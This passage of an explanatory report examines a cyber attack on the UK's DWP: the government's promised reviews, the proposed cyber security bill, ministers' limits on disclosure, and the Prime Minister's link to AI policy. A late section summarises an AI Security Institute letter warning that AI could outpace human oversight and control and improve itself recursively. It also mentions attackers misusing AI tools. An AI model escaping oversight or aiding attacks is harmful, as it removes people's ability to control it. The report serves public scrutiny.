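| Subject | McFadden's description | Downing Street's description | Who leads it | Deadline |
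|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | The attack and the DWP's handling of it | An "urgent investigation" into the cause | The government's chief information security officer, according to McFadden | None announced |
| The DWP's systems | The resilience of the department's digital infrastructure | Lessons for the rest of government | Experts, not yet named | None announced |
| Other departments | How to speed up cyber defence across Whitehall | A "rapid" review of all departments' cyber defences | Someone appointed by the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant | None announced |

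These are probably the same three reviews, but the differences in wording affect what they might find. An investigation into the cause would establish how the attackers got in, but it could finish without considering whether the DWP noticed them quickly enough, whether it needed to close so many services, or why Universal Credit was offline for most of a week. McFadden's version also covers the department's handling, and it is more specific because he said who would lead it.

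Martin noted it was unclear how the urgent investigation differed from the normal procedure after an attack on the government. The DWP was already investigating with the NCSC and GC3 three days before Burnham told MPs he had ordered it. The new investigation may mean only that a more senior official will collect their findings and report to the prime minister.

The two descriptions of the expert-led review differ more. One is of an assessment of the DWP's infrastructure, which would have to cover its ageing applications and the connections between them and could take months. The other is of lessons for other departments, which could fill a few pages. Downing Street said it had asked the DWP to "take forward" this review, so the department will apparently commission an assessment of its own systems. That is common practice, and the DWP's staff know the systems best, but the result will be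 more convincing if the experts can publish their conclusions without the department's approval. They could usefully establish whether the DWP repaired the 36 most critical old systems in 2025-26, as it had planned.

The review of other departments will start with much evidence already available. In January 2025, the National Audit Office reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government systems. It also found that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were. The Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 set out how to improve departments' security. A rapid review is unlikely to add much to this general picture. It could more usefully check whether attackers could get into other departments the same way they got into the DWP, but it needs the results of the first review to do that.

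All three reviews are inside government. The chief information security officer does not work for the DWP and so has some distance from its decisions. But central government's cyber teams wrote the standards the department was following and organised the checks on them. If those standards were too weak, or the checks missed something, the officer would be judging the work of close colleagues.

The National Audit Office could investigate independently, as it did after the WannaCry ransomware attack disrupted the NHS in May 2017. Five months later, the office reported that NHS organisations could have prevented that attack with basic IT security. The office has a legal right to see departments' documents, and it reports to Parliament.

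Several questions about the attack don't clearly belong to any of the three reviews. The NCSC and the police would normally work out who was responsible. Neither list mentions the ministers' claim about AI, so it is unclear whether anyone will publish a judgement on it. The ICO, not the government, decides whether the DWP broke data protection law.

Claimants' losses are the most surprising omission. Neither list mentions late payments, unanswered calls, or the disabled people who could not backdate their claims. McFadden's phrase about the DWP's "handling" of the attack could include all of these, but a security specialist would probably look at how the department contained the attack. Lilian Greenwood's written answers of 3 December, on cost, and 7 December, on self-employed claimants, do not mention the reviews.

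### What the Bill requires

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025. In March 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told MPs that it would protect essential digital services, according to Hansard's *Cyber-security* (2026). A ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025) introduced the bill with the example of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for NHS hospitals in London. Criminals attacked Synnovis with ransomware in June 2024, delaying more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributing to a patient's death.

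The Synnovis case helps explain the Bill's design. Regulations from 2018 imposed security duties on large providers of services such as energy, water, transport and healthcare, but a hospital could meet its duties and still lose blood testing if a supplier was attacked. The Bill therefore extends the duties to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and lets regulators designate other suppliers as critical.

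An organisation covered by the Bill must take appropriate and proportionate steps to manage the risks to its systems. The Bill as introduced also requires it to notify its regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72, with copies of both to the NCSC. The 2018 regulations allow up to 72 hours to report an incident. Regulators can inspect the organisation, demand information and order it to fix problems. The maximum fine for the most serious failures is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

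These rules did not cover government departments, which had to follow central government policy instead. In December 2025, the minister Ian Murray told an MP who had asked about departments with repeated cyber incidents that the Government Cyber Security Policy Handbook set "clear expectations" for responding to incidents, including plans for notifying the relevant bodies (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025)). The handbook's requirements may be much the same as the Bill's, but ministers can change them without a vote in Parliament, and no outside regulator can fine a department for ignoring them.

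### What the amendment would change

The amendment alone would change none of this. The Prime Minister's Office said it would "commit to a review of whether government services should be covered". KBY Technologies suggested that departments could face the Bill's reporting duties if the amendment passed, but the government would first have to carry out the review, and it could then decide against covering departments. If it decided in favour, it would still have to choose a regulator and bring the change into law.

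There is a reasonable case for leaving departments out of the proposed law. They already answer to Parliament, and a fine would move public money from one government account to another. A regulator would also need to be independent of ministers to police their departments with any confidence. However, the National Audit Office had found that departments were not meeting their existing responsibilities under government policy. It is also awkward for the government to demand more of a water company than of the department that pays 24 million people.

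The DWP detected the attack late on Thursday 26 November and was working with the NCSC by 8:11 the next morning. If the Bill had been in force since January 2026 and had covered the DWP, the department would have had to send its first notification by late Friday and its full report by late Sunday. The 24-hour rule would therefore have made little or no difference to how soon the government's specialists knew about the attack.

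The Bill might have made more difference before the attack. An inspector could have checked which of the department's old systems an intruder could reach from the internet and ordered it to repair the worst ones by a fixed date. The DWP's own repair programme ran to the end of 2028-29. A regulator might have demanded faster work or accepted the timetable as proportionate given the shortage of money and skilled staff. Without knowing how the attackers got in, nobody can tell whether an order to repair old software would have stopped them.

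After the attack, a regulator could have investigated independently and fined the DWP. The maximum fine would presumably have been £17 million, because the DWP has no commercial turnover. That is about 0.2% of the department's annual spending on staff, computers and other running costs, so the embarrassment would probably have mattered more than the money.

Even if the Bill had covered the DWP in the same way as a hospital, Universal Credit claimants would not have learned much more, because the department would not have had to tell them how the attack happened. Under the Bill, organisations report incidents to regulators and the NCSC, which do not normally publish the reports. Data centres and managed IT providers must also notify customers likely to be affected by an incident, but those customers are mostly other organisations.

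### Whately's criticism and McFadden's reply

Helen Whately, the Conservative shadow work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that the DWP had flagged cyber security as a high risk in its annual report. According to KBY Technologies, McFadden replied that he had raised the subject internally the previous week.

Whately was right about the rating, which the department had published well before the attack. It supports the criticism that ministers had been warned, but not that they had done nothing. A risk register records dangers that an organisation is still dealing with, and a low rating for cyber risk would have been more worrying.

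McFadden's reply was weak. The previous week began on Monday 23 November, and the department detected the attack on the Thursday. If he spoke to officials before then, perhaps prompted by the NCSC's warning on the Tuesday, he was paying attention but left almost no time to act. If he spoke to them afterwards, the conversation is not evidence of how well the department had prepared. He would have done better to list what the DWP had repaired since it published the rating.

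Both parties share some responsibility for the department's old systems. Many of these systems were already ageing when the Conservatives governed from 2010 to 2024, and Labour had been in office for more than two years by the time of the attack. McFadden was a senior Cabinet Office minister for his first year in government, when the Cabinet Office was still in charge of government cyber security.

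### Why McFadden would not promise full disclosure

During the same Commons exchanges, McFadden would not commit to disclosing the attack's full scope, its origin, its cost and the number of people affected. He argued that too much detail could help future attackers. That argument is much stronger for some of these details than for others.

The argument that disclosure would help attackers applies best to the scope of the breach, if describing it means naming the systems the attackers reached and the weaknesses that let them in. It holds at least until other departments have fixed the same weaknesses. McFadden could still describe the scope in general terms without helping anyone break in, for example by confirming whether the attackers reached any system holding bank details.

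Officials normally don't say where an attack came from this early in an investigation. The day before McFadden spoke, Education Secretary Lucy Powell also declined to speculate about whether Russia or another state was responsible, according to The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks* (2026).

In October 2018, 17 months after WannaCry, the health department published an estimate that the attack had cost the NHS £92 million, including lost appointments and the work of restoring its computers. Greenwood's answer that the DWP had made no estimate within a week was therefore understandable, but security is not a good reason to withhold one later, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

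It is also hard to see how an attacker could use the number of people affected, if that means people who were paid late or could not make a claim. If it means people whose data was stolen, an early figure might help a gang demanding money, because the gang would learn how much the victim knew. But by then the DWP might have to tell those people anyway under data protection law.

The department released some numbers that reflected well on its response. Powell told Sky News that about 2.5 million payments would go out on the Monday. KBY, again citing The Register, reported that the DWP had moved 1,400 staff to its phone lines. The Guardian reported 600 civil servants; KBY's figure may be higher because it includes the department's own employees. But when Steve Darling asked how many payments people had missed, the DWP gave him no number.

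In McFadden's defence, he was speaking four days after the department detected the attack and could not have known what a full account would contain. If he had promised to disclose everything, he might later have had to break that promise or reveal something dangerous. He did not rule out publishing more later.

The government was more open about the attack on the Legal Aid Agency. When Sarah Sackman first told the Commons about it in May 2025, she said she could not share everything during the investigation, but that the government wished to be "as transparent as possible with Parliament", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Legal Aid Agency* (2025). She gave MPs the date the agency noticed the attack and the period the stolen data covered.

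The government had also said that the stolen records went back to 2007, which turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, Sackman told MPs that a small proportion were older, mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s, and that the earliest confirmed record dated from 1978. This gives some support to McFadden's caution, because people with older cases had believed for 17 months that they were safe. But they learned otherwise only because the agency kept analysing the data and the minister kept reporting to Parliament.

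Sackman also said that criminals had exploited vulnerabilities in the agency's IT systems and copied data from them. That is more detail than the DWP has disclosed about its own attack, and it would not help a hacker.

The British Library went much further after a ransomware gang attacked it in October 2023. The following March it published a detailed review that other organisations could use to check their own systems. The library reported that the intruders had taken about 600 gigabytes of files and had probably come in through a remote access server that lacked an extra login check. The library is a less sensitive target than the DWP, and it had taken months to rebuild its systems, but its example shows that an organisation can explain a break-in publicly once it has closed the route the attackers used.

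Ministers can privately give any details that have to stay secret to a small group of MPs. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, regularly receives secret evidence, and ministers can also brief the chairs of other committees in confidence. Either arrangement would let someone outside government check the official account, although claimants would have to trust that person's judgement.

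### How Burnham connected the attack to AI policy

Andy Burnham was already planning an international agreement on AI before the attack. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 to seek common standards for the most advanced AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

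At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked Burnham about the dangers of both AI-enabled attacks on Britain and AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. Burnham mostly addressed the second. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham returned to the DWP once, to introduce the NCSC's figure on the rise in AI-assisted attacks, and concluded that "something is changing".

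He based the rest of his answer on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), a research organisation within DSIT that tests advanced AI models. The four-page letter is dated 29 November in its title, and Downing Street published it the next afternoon. Constantin wrote that the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written it on Saturday. The 29th was a Sunday, so they may have drafted it the day before.

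De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up their work. They cited Anthropic's report that its models had led 26% of its research work in August, with a person watching. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Their main warning was that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they said this was also highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof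 these methods would work on more powerful systems.

None of the passages that Burnham read out or the press quoted refers to the DWP. They are about controlling future AI systems, whereas in the attack, if the government is right, people misused existing AI tools. The DWP did not name the institute among the bodies investigating the attack. The letter is therefore not evidence that AI was used against the department, although it reached Burnham at the same time and he presented the two together.

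Burnham's language was stronger than the institute's. He told the committee that "we're at the tipping point" where AI could become a technology that causes significant harm, Constantin reported. The press release quoted him as saying that the world was "approaching" a dangerous tipping point. The directors had written only that capabilities "could" outrun control. The spoken version appeared in headlines such as ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His statements about the attack that day followed the same pattern.

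Burnham wants G20 members to agree what he calls the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four principles for it:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and its makers keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

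These resemble proposals MPs had already made. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published eight days before the DWP detected the attack, covered independent checks on companies' safety claims and mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed its report.

Only the fourth principle is very relevant to an attack like the one on the DWP, but a new agreement could not recall the open models that many recent attackers had already downloaded. It might lead companies to test future models more carefully before releasing them openly, a subject Byrne's committee also covered under the heading "irreversible release". Trump's opposition is a serious obstacle because the G20 cannot enforce its agreements and American companies make many of the leading models.

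The second principle is also awkward for the government. On the same day that Burnham called for AI developers to be open about what they know and quick to report incidents, his work and pensions secretary declined to promise full disclosure of an attack on a government department. The two positions are compatible if developers may report in confidence, but Burnham wanted them to be open with the public as well as with governments.

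He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said the AI Security Institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. That evening he sent the Liaison Committee a two-page follow-up, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

### The National Cyber Action Plan

On 30 November, Downing Street said it would publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. Martin reported that the government had repeatedly delayed the plan. MPs were discussing it as early as 4 December 2025, according to Hansard's *National Infrastructure* (2025), so it was in preparation for at least a year.

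The national plan is meant to protect businesses and the public from criminals and hostile states. The similarly named Government Cyber Action Plan covers departments and other public bodies. Downing Street called the national plan a "generational upgrade" to the country's cyber defences but announced none of its measures in advance. The attack came less than two weeks before the plan's publication date, so officials had little time to add anything substantial in response, and the reviews were unlikely to report by then.

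The plan may therefore do little for the DWP's own systems. The money Downing Street mentioned alongside it may not help them much either. The Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Some of the AI-based defences might end up in central departments, but Downing Street did not say how much of the money, if any, would go to replacing the DWP's old software.
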